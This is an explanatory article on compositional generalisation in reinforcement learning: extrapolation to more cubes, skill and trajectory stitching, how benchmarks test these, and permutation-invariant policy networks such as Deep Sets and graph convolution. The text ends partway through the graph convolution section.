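# Compositional generalisation in reinforcement learning: more entities and new combinations of sub-goals

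## What extrapolation and stitching mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by rewarding the results of its actions instead of showing it the correct ones. In this field, compositional generalisation is an agent's ability to handle new combinations of familiar tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) mentions two kinds of new combination: a different number of objects in the environment, and a different composition of goals. For example, a robot arm that has learned to rearrange three cubes may face six, and an arm that has learned to push cubes and, separately, to flip switches may have to do both in the same task. Nobody can train a robot on every number and mixture of objects it will meet, so its usefulness depends largely on compositional generalisation.

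### A robot arm and some cubes

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one example. *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) simulates a Fetch robot arm that pushes cubes to marked positions on a table. The agent is the software that controls the arm. At each time step it receives the state, a list of numbers giving the position and velocity of the gripper and its fingers, and the pose and velocity of every cube. It returns an action, here four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper and the fourth sets the distance between its fingers. Pushing needs no grip, so the fourth is disabled unless the experiment involves stacking. An episode is one run from a starting scene until time is up, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

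After each action the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. In the sparse version of the task the reward is 0 when every cube lies close enough to its target and −1 otherwise. A dense version depends on the average distance between cubes and targets, so partial progress already changes it. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which every further step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ:

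Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Zhou and colleagues set γ to 0.98, so a reward 50 steps later counts for about 36 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A policy is the rule that picks the action. A Q-function, or critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Both are usually neural networks. In goal-conditioned learning, both networks also take the goal as input. The policy then maps the current state and a goal to an action, so a robot arm can use the same network for any arrangement of cubes.

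An entity is one object or agent in the environment, described by its own state vector, such as a cube's position and velocity. A sub-goal is the target state for one entity, and the full goal is the set of all sub-goals. Zhou and colleagues formally model tasks using these pairs of entities and sub-goals. They give the example of a robot that arranges the pieces on a chessboard, which has 32 entities and 32 sub-goals. Some sub-goals depend on others, because a piece standing on another piece's target square has to move first.

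A waypoint is an intermediate state of the whole scene on the way to the goal, for example the table with the red cube in place and the other two untouched. Like many others, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a waypoint a "subgoal" in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, but Zhou and colleagues use that word for the target of a single cube.

### Why a plain network has no room for a fourth cube

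The standard network in this kind of control is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes one vector of fixed length and passes it through layers of learned weights. To use an MLP as a policy, the designer joins the numbers describing the gripper, the cubes and the sub-goals into one vector. Suppose the gripper takes 10 numbers, each cube 6 and each cube's sub-goal 3. Three cubes then make a vector of 10 + 3 × 9 = 37 numbers, and the first layer has weights for 37 inputs. A fourth cube and its sub-goal add nine numbers that have no weights, so the network cannot process the new vector.

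The usual workaround is padding. The designer sets a maximum before training, say six cubes, and fills the empty places with zeros. A network trained on at most three cubes can then run on four. However, training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its input, and the inputs for the fourth place were always zero. The weights applied to the fourth cube's position and velocity therefore still have their random starting values. What the network learned about the first cube does not carry over automatically either, because each place in the vector has its own weights. Networks that apply the same weights to every cube avoid both problems, and much of the research on extrapolation is about them.

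### Extrapolation and the two kinds of stitching

Extrapolation means succeeding with more or fewer entities than in training. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, train a policy on three cubes and test it on one to six. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the new task.

Skill stitching means combining skills from separate training tasks within one new task. In the cube example from the same work, a single policy trains on two tasks, pushing two cubes to their targets and stacking one cube on another, with one task chosen at random for each episode. At test time, the arm must first push one cube into position and then stack the other on top of it, although no training episode required both skills.

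A second test in that work adds switches. The policy trains on two cubes in some episodes and two switches in others, and is then tested on all four objects together. (A switch's state takes fewer numbers than a cube's, so it is padded with zeros at the end, and every entity has an extra bit that marks it as a cube or a switch.) Each training task had two entities and the test has four, so the policy has to extrapolate as well as stitch. Push-and-stack uses only two cubes, so it is a cleaner test of stitching.

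Trajectory stitching means reaching a goal from a starting state when no training trajectory contains both. For example, if some recordings show the arm pushing a cube from the left edge of the table to the middle, and others show it pushing a cube from the middle to the right edge, an agent that can stitch can move the cube from the left edge to the right, even though no recording shows the whole route. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a traveller who has never gone from the airport to a particular sight, but can find the taxi stand and get anywhere from there. Stitching matters especially in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out the missing route. It is useful in robotics because the best behaviour "may not exist in any single trajectory of a dataset", according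 to *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), which presents a method for splicing recorded robot motions.

Papers use "stitching" for both of these abilities. Zhou and colleagues use it for combining skills. In the "stitch" datasets of OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, it refers to combining trajectories. *MSPR* (2026) describes these trajectories as short fragments, none of which reaches the test goals by itself. Even when applied to trajectories, the word has several meanings. Ghugare and colleagues count three properties that go by the name: connecting a start and a goal never seen together, picking out a short route that is rare in the data, and judging policies other than those that collected the data. *NEEDLEWORK* also counts cutting a detour out of a single recording as stitching.

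The two main senses of stitching differ in what is new at test time. In trajectory stitching, the agent has seen both the start and the goal in training, but not paired with each other. In skill stitching, the scene itself may be new, as when an agent trained on cubes alone and switches alone is tested on a table with both. A single cube is enough to test trajectory stitching, but a method that does well on that test may still fail on a table with cubes and switches.

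### New features and new sets of objects

Compositional generalisation can also have a milder meaning, which is handling new combinations of known attributes. If an agent has pushed red cubes and blue cylinders, a blue cube combines a known colour with a known shape. The number of entities and the length of the input stay the same. Haramati and colleagues separate this from changes to the scene as a whole. They treat new combinations of an object's position and colour as a question of how much training data an agent needs, whereas they test changes to the set of objects directly, by adding and removing cubes.

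*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that observations of some sets of objects do not determine what happens with an unseen set, unless one makes further assumptions. In its traffic example, the data come from scenes where at most one signal controls each car, and a driver usually brakes when that signal tells pedestrians to walk. The rules "brake if any signal shows walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals show walk" agree when there is no signal or one signal, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. But if a car is under two signals that both show walk, and nobody is crossing, the first rule has the driver brake and the second has the driver go on. Drivers in the example do the opposite of the rule one time in five, so the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

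The theorem is about causal models, not policies, but the difficulty seems to carry over. Many functions that agree on every three-cube scene differ on scenes with four cubes. If an agent trained only on three-cube scenes succeeds with four, something besides the data must also contribute, and the structure of its network is an obvious candidate.

### How difficulty grows with number

The number of possible scenes rises steeply with the number of objects. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world in which an agent carries boxes to targets. On a 4 by 4 grid, three identical boxes can be arranged in C(16, 3) = 560 ways, and six in C(16, 6) = 8,008. A goal-conditioned policy has to deal with pairs of current and desired arrangements, and the number of pairs rises from about 314,000 to about 64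 million. If every box has its own target, as the cubes on the robot's table do, swapping two boxes makes a new scene, so there are 3,360 arrangements of three boxes and 5,765,760 of six. An agent does not need to see every scene, but any fixed amount of training covers a rapidly shrinking share of them as more boxes are added.

Tasks with more entities usually also take longer. Zhou and colleagues allow 50 time steps for each cube and 20 for each switch, so an episode with three cubes lasts up to 150 steps and one with six cubes up to 300. This affects learning because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, a reward 150 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away for about 0.2 per cent. Haramati and colleagues name two obstacles to learning accurate values in scenes with many objects, the number of possible states and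 the distance over which reward information has to travel. Both grow with the number of entities.

Most experiments therefore combine the two difficulties. A policy that handles three cubes and fails with six may have failed because a table with six cubes was unfamiliar, or because it had to avoid serious mistakes for twice as long. One of the tasks in Bortkiewicz and colleagues partly separates the two. The number of boxes on the grid stays fixed, but some already stand on their targets in training and none do in the test, so the test requires more work with the same number of objects.

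### Temporal difference and Monte Carlo learning

A critic can learn its estimates in two ways, and the choice bears directly on trajectory stitching. In Monte Carlo learning the estimate for a state and action moves towards the return that actually followed in the recorded trajectory. In temporal difference (TD) learning it moves towards the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues write the two updates as follows, with r for the reward of the step:

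Monte Carlo: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Gₜ

TD: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← r + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

In a simple example, a cube can be in three places, Left, Middle and Right, and the goal is Right. For simplicity, the reward is 1 on arrival at Right and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.98. The data consist of two recordings. In one, the arm pushes the cube from Left to Middle, and the recording stops. In the other, the arm pushes the cube from Middle to Right and receives the reward. Both methods learn from the second recording that Q(Middle, push) = 1. The recording that starts at Left contains no reward, so the Monte Carlo update gives Q(Left, push) = 0, however often the agent goes through the data. The TD update uses the value of pushing from Middle, so it gives Q(Left, push) = 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. With TD, the critic therefore assigns a high value to the push from Left as a first step to Right, although no recording shows the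 cube moving all the way from Left to Right.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* offers an everyday version. A commuter with long experience of driving home moves to a new office with a new car park, but still joins the motorway at the same place. TD learning can add the time from the new car park to the motorway to an estimate for the rest that is already good. Monte Carlo learning has to wait for complete journeys from the new car park. (In practice both methods move the old estimate only a fraction of the way at each update, so that one unlucky trip behind a slow lorry does not count for too much.)

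When estimates are built on other estimates, an error in the value of Middle carries over into the value of Left. Haramati and colleagues point out that such errors compound over long tasks. The example also assumes that both recordings pass through exactly the same Middle. On a real table, where positions and velocities vary continuously, two trajectories almost never share a state, so the critic has to give similar values to states that are merely close. A neural network tends to do this whichever update trains it. Some stitching might therefore be possible with Monte Carlo learning too, but experiments are needed to show how much. Neither update enables a network to handle a fourth cube, because both assume that the network can already process the scene.

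## How the two abilities are tested

To test compositional generalisation, researchers leave certain scenes or tasks out of training, such as scenes with more than three cubes or tasks that need two skills at once, and then measure how often the agent succeeds on them. Researchers differ in what they leave out. Some well-known tasks with several objects use the same number of objects in training and test, and an agent can pass some supposed tests of stitching without joining any trajectories. Researchers also use different rules for counting a success, and the choice of rule can double a score with six cubes.

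### More and fewer objects

Zhou and colleagues released the first version of their Fetch robot tasks in March 2022. In N-Push the arm pushes N cubes to their targets, in N-Switch it flips N switches, each to one of two settings, and a mixed family of tasks has N of both. The split described earlier, with three cubes in training and one to six in the test, also applies to switches. In the mixed family, a policy trains on two cubes and two switches and is tested on one to three of each. An episode succeeds only if the arm achieves every sub-goal. The researchers train with five random seeds and, from each run, test the version of the policy that did best on its training task, so the test scenes don't affect which version they choose.

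As a yardstick, Zhou and colleagues built what they call an oracle. It consists of separate policies for pushing, flipping and stacking, plus a hand-written rule. The rule picks an object, runs the matching policy until the object meets its sub-goal, and then moves on to the next one. The oracle never has to extrapolate, because it deals with one sub-goal at a time. It can still fail, for instance by knocking one cube off the table while pushing another. Its score with six cubes therefore gives a rough idea of how hard six cubes are in themselves, apart from being unfamiliar. (It is not a ceiling, though, since some learned policies beat it with six switches.)

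In their main experiments on tasks without stacking, Zhou and colleagues switched off collisions between cubes to make training easier, so one cube can pass through another. The gripper can still hit a cube by accident, but a policy can treat the cubes as nearly separate problems, which probably makes extrapolation easier. When the researchers repeated the N-Push test with collisions on, success rates fell by about 15 per cent for all methods.

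Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) set a similar test in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, but do not tell the agent where the cubes are. The agent sees the table through fixed cameras and receives the goal as images. It controls a simulated arm that pushes cubes of different colours. In the extrapolation test, it trains on three cubes and is then tested on one to six, with colours drawn at random from a set of six. The training reward depends on the cubes' true positions, but at test time the agent works from images alone. It succeeds if every cube lies within a set distance of its target.

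With images, both the policy and the model that turns each image into a set of entities may have to extrapolate. Haramati and colleagues train the image model separately, before the reinforcement learning starts, on pictures of scenes with six cubes, so in the six-cube test only the policy has to handle an unfamiliar number. In a variation called cube sorting, both have to handle more cubes than they were trained on. The agent trains on one red, one green and one blue cube. It then receives a goal image with up to three cubes and a table with up to twelve, four of each colour, and has to gather the cubes on the table around the target of the matching colour.

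The same work includes three tasks that keep the number of cubes fixed but make the cubes get in each other's way:

- Adjacent-Goals puts the targets of three cubes right next to each other, so that pushing the last cube home can dislodge the others.
- Small-Table also has three cubes, on a much smaller table, where a careless push sends a cube over the edge.
- Ordered-Push has two cubes and a corridor only one cube wide. The arm cannot pull a cube out again, so the cube that belongs at the back has to go in first.

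A controller that handles the objects in arbitrary order, as the oracle does, would fail in about half of the Ordered-Push episodes. These tasks show whether a policy considers several objects at once, which N-Push without collisions hardly requires, but they do not measure extrapolation.

### New combinations of skills

The Fetch suite tests skill stitching with the two combinations described earlier: cubes with switches, and pushing followed by stacking. A score on a combined task is hard to interpret without the scores on its parts. If a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes with two cubes and 80 per cent with two switches, and the failures are independent, it will succeed in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of episodes with all four objects, even if it combines the skills perfectly. If a policy never learned the parts, as happened with the plain MLP of Zhou and colleagues in the test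 with cubes and switches, the combined score cannot be used to judge its stitching.

CompoSuite, a 2022 benchmark of simulated robot arms, recombines more elements. Each task pairs one of four arms with one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings and one of four objectives, such as putting the object on a shelf. This makes 4⁴ = 256 tasks, and an agent can train on some of them and be tested on the others. For example, an agent that has put a box on a shelf with one arm and a plate in a bin with another may have to put the plate on the shelf with the first arm. This is the milder kind of compositional generalisation, new combinations of known attributes. CompoSuite does not test extrapolation, because every task has a single object to move, or skill stitching in the sense used here, because each episode has only one objective.

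### Start-goal pairs that were not new

In a test of trajectory stitching, no training trajectory should contain both the start and the goal. D4RL, a widely used collection of datasets for offline learning, includes mazes that were supposed to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in the test already occurred in the training data. The policy that collected the data had travelled from one region of the maze to a few goal regions, and the test drew its starts and goals from similar regions. A high score on these mazes is therefore not evidence of stitching. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain why methods that only imitate recorded actions did so well on them.

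The recordings were also too regular. In the top corridor of D4RL's smallest maze, for example, the recorded agent always moves right. A policy can learn to go right there whatever the goal is, and may then happen to reach a goal that was never paired with that start in the recordings.

Ghugare and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy problem with five states, where the only moves are up and right. They trained a network to imitate recorded moves for a given goal, then tested it on a route between two states that never occurred in the same recording. Three of ten training runs succeeded. The networks in those runs had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal, and up happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they saw that goal, whatever the state. The researchers then changed the data so that the correct move from the starting state depended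 on the goal, and all ten runs failed.

For their own experiments they collected new data in the same mazes. Several policies each move around in their own region, and the regions overlap only slightly. Each policy's starts and goals are random, so the recordings run in both directions along a corridor. In the test, an agent must find routes from one region to another. No recording contains such a route, so the agent has to join pieces from different policies.

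*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) cites this problem with D4RL and offers "stitch" datasets for its own mazes. The agent is a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. Each trajectory spans at most four cells of the maze, and the agent has to join up to eight trajectories to complete a test route. In the "stitch" data for AntSoccer, a football version, some trajectories show the ant walking through the maze without the ball, and others show it dribbling a ball that is already close by. In the test, the ant has to reach the ball and then dribble it to the goal. Walking and dribbling are different skills, so AntSoccer comes close to skill stitching, although its datasets have the same label as the maze datasets. OGBench has no "stitch" datasets for robot arms.

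### A grid that separates stitching from unfamiliar scenes

Bortkiewicz and colleagues use a grid, where every state is discrete, so it is clear whether two trajectories pass through the same state. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box and put it down. Unlike a player in the puzzle game Sokoban, it can never get stuck, because there are no walls and it carries the boxes. It learns online, from 500 million steps of its own experience. An attempt succeeds when all boxes are on targets. The researchers report the generalisation gap, which is the difference between success on the training task and on the test task.

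In the Quarters test, the board is divided into quarters. During training, all boxes start in one quarter and their targets lie in a neighbouring one. At test time, the targets lie in the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent has seen boxes and targets in every quarter, but never in this combination. It can solve the task by moving all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter and from there to the targets, and it has practised both halves separately. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call this exact stitching, because the first half can end at the same waypoint where the second begins.

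In the Few-to-Many test, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do at test time. A typical version has three boxes on a 5 by 5 grid, one of which starts on its target during training. The researchers call this generalised stitching because the training data contain no shared waypoint where two recorded halves of the solution could be joined.

The two tests also differ in whether the agent can stay among familiar states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test closed if every solution can stay within the states that occurred in training, and open if good solutions are likely to leave them. Few-to-Many is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so all arrangements of boxes are familiar and only their pairing with the goal is new. Quarters is open because carrying one box straight to the diagonal quarter while the others remain in the middle creates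 an arrangement that never occurred in training. If the agent then fails, it may be because it cannot handle the unfamiliar arrangement rather than because it cannot stitch.

This problem grows quickly with the number of boxes. On a 6 by 6 grid, a single box can stand in 36 places, and training covers them all. Three boxes have C(36, 3) = 7,140 possible arrangements, but only 2,928 of these (41 per cent) fit into two neighbouring quarters. With four boxes, the share is 20 per cent. An agent that always moves the boxes directly to the next quarter during training never sees the other arrangements. Quarters with one box is therefore closed in practice, while Quarters with four boxes measures stitching and robustness to unfamiliar scenes together. Whether a test is closed also depends on the training data, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues note. If an agent visits nearly every arrangement while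 exploring in training, the same test becomes closed.

### What the robot-arm tasks in OGBench measure

OGBench has three sets of offline tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one set, Cube, the arm picks up cubes and places them. Cube has versions with one, two, three and four cubes, each with its own dataset, so an agent tested on four cubes has also trained on four. The Cube tasks therefore test new arrangements but not extrapolation to more cubes. In the training data, a scripted policy repeatedly picks a random cube and puts it down at a random place or on top of another cube, whereas the test goals are particular results such as a stack or a swap.

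Scene contains a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and the window. A test goal may require the arm to unlock the drawer, open it, put the cube inside and close it, and the longest goal takes eight such actions. The recordings include all of these objects, so Scene tests whether an agent can put known actions in the right order, but not whether it can handle a new set of objects.

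In Puzzle, the arm presses buttons on a board, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The agent has to produce a given colour pattern. The largest board has 24 buttons and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 patterns, so the agent will usually face patterns that are missing from the data. Again, though, the number of buttons never changes.

Park and colleagues score every task on five fixed pairs of start and goal, with slight random variation, and average the results. A score of 20 per cent can mean a method always solves one of the five goals and never solves the other four. In 2024, with object positions as input, the best of six methods reached 68 per cent with one cube, 40 per cent with two, 4 per cent with three and 0 per cent with four. Each agent had trained with the same number of cubes as in its test, so an unfamiliar number of cubes cannot explain the decline.

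Researchers now use OGBench in several ways, and the scores are not interchangeable. Its single-task variants fix one of the five goals and add a matching reward to the data. The agent no longer has to respond to different goals, so these variants test learning of long tasks more than generalisation. There is also a dataset of 100 million transitions (recorded steps) for four cubes, and a method trained on it has a large advantage over one trained on a few million.

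In 2026, Haramati and colleagues used Cube to test extrapolation. Their agents train on up to 3 million transitions from scenes with three cubes and are then tested on scenes with one to six. In the main version, called PPP-Cube for "pick, place and push", starts and goals are random and the colours change from episode to episode. Another version, Stack-Cube, tests only stacking. With three cubes in both training and test, their best agent succeeded in 82.5 per cent of PPP-Cube episodes when given the cubes' positions and 64.3 per cent when given images. Haramati and colleagues write that no earlier method had achieved non-trivial results on such tasks with more than two objects and this amount of data.

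These figures are much higher than those from 2024, but much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. HIQL, one of the six methods in the original comparison, scored 3 per cent on OGBench's three-cube task, while an agent based on HIQL scored 48.3 per cent on PPP-Cube with three cubes.

### Scoring rules

OGBench ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and counts it as a success. In their 2026 experiments, Haramati and colleagues let the episode continue, so that the agent has to reach the goal and hold it. Their reasons are that a stack of cubes should still be standing after the arm lets go, and that under OGBench's rule an agent in Scene can do fairly well by trying one configuration after another without using the goal.

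A rough count shows how large the second effect could be. Scene has 2⁴ = 16 configurations if we ignore the cube and treat the drawer and the window as either open or shut. An agent that worked through all 16 in every episode would score 100 per cent on these goals if the episode ended as soon as it reached the goal. At a random moment, however, it would be in the right configuration one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time.

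Most of these tests also count an episode as a success only if every sub-goal is met, so an episode with five of six cubes in place is a failure. In their 2024 experiments with images, Haramati and colleagues reported both the success rate and the share of sub-goals met for an agent trained on three cubes. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. It shows the share of sub-goals met raised to the power of the number of cubes, which is what the success rate would be if each cube succeeded or failed independently.

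| Cubes in the test | Success rate | Share of sub-goals met | Success rate if cubes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| 3 (as in training) | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% | 51.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% | 31.8% |

With six cubes, the agent completed fewer than half of the episodes but put more than four fifths of the cubes in place. Between three and six cubes, the share of episodes completed fell by more than half, while the share of cubes put in place fell by about an eighth. With four or more cubes, the measured success rate is higher than it would be if each cube failed independently, so several cubes tend to fail in the same episode.

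The calculation also shows roughly how much of the decline comes from the rule itself. If the agent had still placed each cube with a probability of 94.2 per cent when there were six, and the placements were independent, it would have succeeded about 70 per cent of the time (0.942⁶). About 14 of the 44 percentage points lost between three and six cubes can therefore be attributed to having more cubes to place. The other 30 are lost because the agent places each cube less reliably when the scene contains more of them.

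The share of sub-goals met also has a weakness, because it gives credit for cubes that need no work. In the training version of Few-to-Many with three boxes, one of them already in place, an agent that did nothing would meet a third of its sub-goals. Measuring the distance between each cube and its target avoids the sharp cut between success and failure. In the same 2024 experiments, the average distance grew by a factor of 1.8 when the number of cubes rose from three to six, while the distance for the worst-placed cube grew by a factor of 2.6. In 2026, Haramati and colleagues used a task with Tetris-like blocks, where position and rotation both matter, and measured how much of each block overlapped with its target, so a slightly turned block still gets most of the credit.

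## The case for treating entities as an unordered set

Zhou and colleagues make the most detailed case that extrapolation and skill stitching come mostly from the symmetry of the network. They argue that if a policy applies the same weights to every cube and ignores the order in which the cubes are listed, ordinary reinforcement learning should be enough to produce both. Their policies differ from a standard policy only in how the network combines its inputs. They have no library of ready-made movements and no high-level planner that assigns tasks to separate skills. The argument starts from a theorem about the best possible policy, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with the simulated robot arm.

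### Tasks in which order has no meaning

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a discount factor. Zhou and colleagues define a special case for tasks with N entities, the Entity-Factored MDP. Its states and goals have the form

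s = (u, e₁, …, e_N)

g = (g₁, …, g_N)

where u is the state of the agent itself (here the gripper), eᵢ is the state of entity i, and gᵢ is the sub-goal for that entity. Each entity has its own score r̃(eᵢ, gᵢ, u), and the reward depends only on the set of these scores. The rule that combines them can be strict, with a reward only when every cube is on its target, or lenient, with a reward as soon as one cube is. The probabilities of the next state likewise depend on the entities as a set.

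These conditions give the task a symmetry. Let σ stand for any reordering of the entities, for example listing the blue cube before the red one. Then

R(σs, σg) = R(s, g)

P(σs′ | σs, a) = P(s′ | s, a)

When the list is reordered, each sub-goal has to move with its entity, since otherwise the red cube would be assigned the blue cube's target. The entities may differ from each other, but the differences must appear in their state vectors and not in their places on the list. A heavy cube and a light cube fit the definition if each cube's state includes its weight, but not if the simulator makes whichever cube is first on the list heavy.

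### The best policy can ignore the order

Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal Q-function of such a task is permutation invariant, meaning that relisting the entities leaves its output unchanged. The proof uses value iteration, a procedure that computes the optimal Q-function by repeated updates. It starts with Q₀ = 0 for every state, action and goal, and then applies

Qₖ₊₁(s, a, g) = R(s, g) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′, g)

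again and again. The results converge to the optimal Q-function, Q*. (The published proof has the maximum in front of the sum, but the argument works the same way.)

Q₀ is permutation invariant because it is zero everywhere. Now suppose that Qₖ is invariant too, and apply the update to a reordered scene:

Qₖ₊₁(σs, a, σg) = R(σs, σg) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | σs, a) maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′, σg)

By the symmetry of the task, R(σs, σg) equals R(s, g), and P(s′ | σs, a) equals P(σ⁻¹s′ | s, a), where σ⁻¹ undoes the reordering. Because Qₖ is invariant, Qₖ(s′, a′, σg) equals Qₖ(σ⁻¹s′, a′, g). Every term in the sum therefore contains σ⁻¹s′ where the original update has s′. As s′ runs through all states, σ⁻¹s′ runs through the same states in a different order, so the sum does not change, and Qₖ₊₁ has the same value for both lists. By induction, every Qₖ is invariant, and so is their limit Q*. A policy that picks the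 action with the highest Q* can then pick the same action for both lists.

Zhou and colleagues assume discrete states to keep the proof simple. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which deals with rotations instead of reorderings, gives the same argument for continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum. Both are special cases of a result in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which holds for any group of transformations that leave rewards and transitions unchanged. In general, the best action changes along with the scene. If the whole table turns by 90 degrees, the best push turns by 90 degrees too. But listing the cubes in a different order moves nothing on the table, so the best push stays the same.

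Zhou and colleagues state the theorem for "any optimal policy", but this fails when two actions are equally good. Suppose two cubes lie at equal distances to the left and right of the gripper, and it makes no difference which one the arm pushes first. A policy that starts with whichever cube comes first on the list is optimal but not invariant. *Reflex* (2026) states more carefully that at least one optimal policy is invariant. This is enough for a designer to rule out all non-invariant policies in advance without lowering the best achievable return.

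The restriction greatly reduces what a network has to learn. Three cubes can be listed in 3! = 6 orders, and six cubes in 6! = 720. An MLP receives a different input vector for each order and has to learn from data that the same action is correct for all of them. An invariant network produces the same output for every order even before training.

### From a fixed number to a variable one

The theorem compares different orderings of the same N entities. It does not relate a scene with three cubes to a scene with four, so it does not imply extrapolation. For example, a policy that solves every scene with three cubes and holds the gripper still in all others is permutation invariant for every N, but it never extrapolates. A designer can also make an MLP invariant by sorting the cubes from left to right before joining their states into one vector, but the MLP still has no trained weights for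 a fourth cube.

Extrapolation needs a further assumption, that the task follows the same rule at every size. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) states this assumption for networks that encode each element, average the codes and map the average to an output. Such a network transfers exactly from one size to another if the correct output is the same function of that average at every size. Pushing cubes that cannot collide seems close to meeting this condition, because what the arm should do with one cube hardly depends on how many others there are. Pushing cubes on a crowded table is further from meeting it.

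Zhou and colleagues treat extrapolation as a question for experiments rather than deriving it from their theorem. They cite as encouraging a 2021 finding by Press and colleagues that attention-based language models can handle longer texts than they were trained on.

### Deep Sets

All three networks that Zhou and colleagues propose first form one vector for each entity, yᵢ = (u, eᵢ, gᵢ), where u is the gripper's state, eᵢ is the entity's state and gᵢ is the entity's sub-goal. The gripper's state appears in every vector, so the network can relate each cube to the gripper. Their reported parameter counts imply that yᵢ has 29 numbers in the pushing task, 10 for the gripper and 19 for a cube and its target.

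A toy scene with two cubes makes it easier to follow what happens next. Positions lie on a line and the unit is the width of a cube. The gripper is at 0. The red cube is at 1 and its target is at 3, while the blue cube is at 3 and its target is at 4. The triples are therefore

y_red = (0, 1, 3)

y_blue = (0, 3, 4)

The blue cube is standing on the red cube's target, so it has to move first.

Deep Sets is the simplest of the three networks. It applies the same small network φ to every triple, adds the resulting codes, and passes the sum to a second network ρ, which returns the action:

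a = ρ(Σᵢ φ(yᵢ))

Suppose φ returns two numbers, the distance from the gripper to the cube and the distance from the cube to its target. If the red cube's code is (1, 2) and the blue cube's is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3), whichever cube is listed first. A third cube would add a third code to the sum, and the same φ and ρ could still process the scene.

However, adding the codes can lose information. If both cubes stay where they are but the red cube's target moves to 2 and the blue cube's to 5, the codes become (1, 1) and (3, 2). These also add up to (4, 3), although neither target is occupied any more, so no choice of ρ can distinguish the two scenes. A longer code solves the problem. If φ also returns the product of the two distances, the sums become (4, 3, 5) for the original scene and (4, 3, 7) for the new one. ρ must then compute from these totals whether a cube is in the way.

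Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that every permutation-invariant function can be written as ρ(Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)) when the elements come from a countable collection. For continuous values such as positions, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, states the result with the same condition. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, showed that if φ and ρ are continuous, the code also needs at least as many numbers as the set has elements. If it is even one number short, there are functions on which the network does no better in the worst case than one that always outputs zero. The codes in the robot experiments are far above this minimum, with 256 numbers for at most six cubes.

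The theorem does not cover the Deep Sets policy in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, though, because it allows ρ to be any function and their ρ is a single linear layer. The action is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one from each cube, squashed to between −1 and 1. The policy can still deal with one cube at a time by learning to make the contribution large for a cube near the gripper and almost zero for a cube already on its target. But the red cube's contribution is the same whether or not the blue cube is on the red cube's target, so the policy cannot represent a rule such as "leave the red cube until its target is free". The critic does not have this limitation because it has an extra nonlinear layer after the sum.

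Zaheer and colleagues also ran an early test of extrapolation, training networks to add up at most ten digits and testing them on up to 100. Deep Sets did much better than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. The task suits Deep Sets unusually well, because the correct answer is itself a sum and follows the same rule at every size. Even so, small errors accumulate as sets grow. In the version with images of handwritten digits, a classifier that misreads about 1 per cent of single digits would misread at least one in about 40 per cent of sets of 50.

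### Graph convolution

The second network treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each entity and a connection between every pair. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed graph convolution for data such as scientific articles linked by citations. In each layer, a node's new code is a weighted average over the node itself and its neighbours, followed by a learned linear map W and a nonlinear function. (The function here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.) The weights in the average depend only on how many connections each node has. When every node has a connection to every other, they are all equal, and the rule becomes

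hᵢ′ = ReLU(W · (1/N) Σⱼ hⱼ)

The right-hand side is the same for every i. In the toy scene, both cubes receive (2, 1.5), the average of the codes (1, 2) and (3, 1). After one such layer, the network no longer has separate codes for red and blue.

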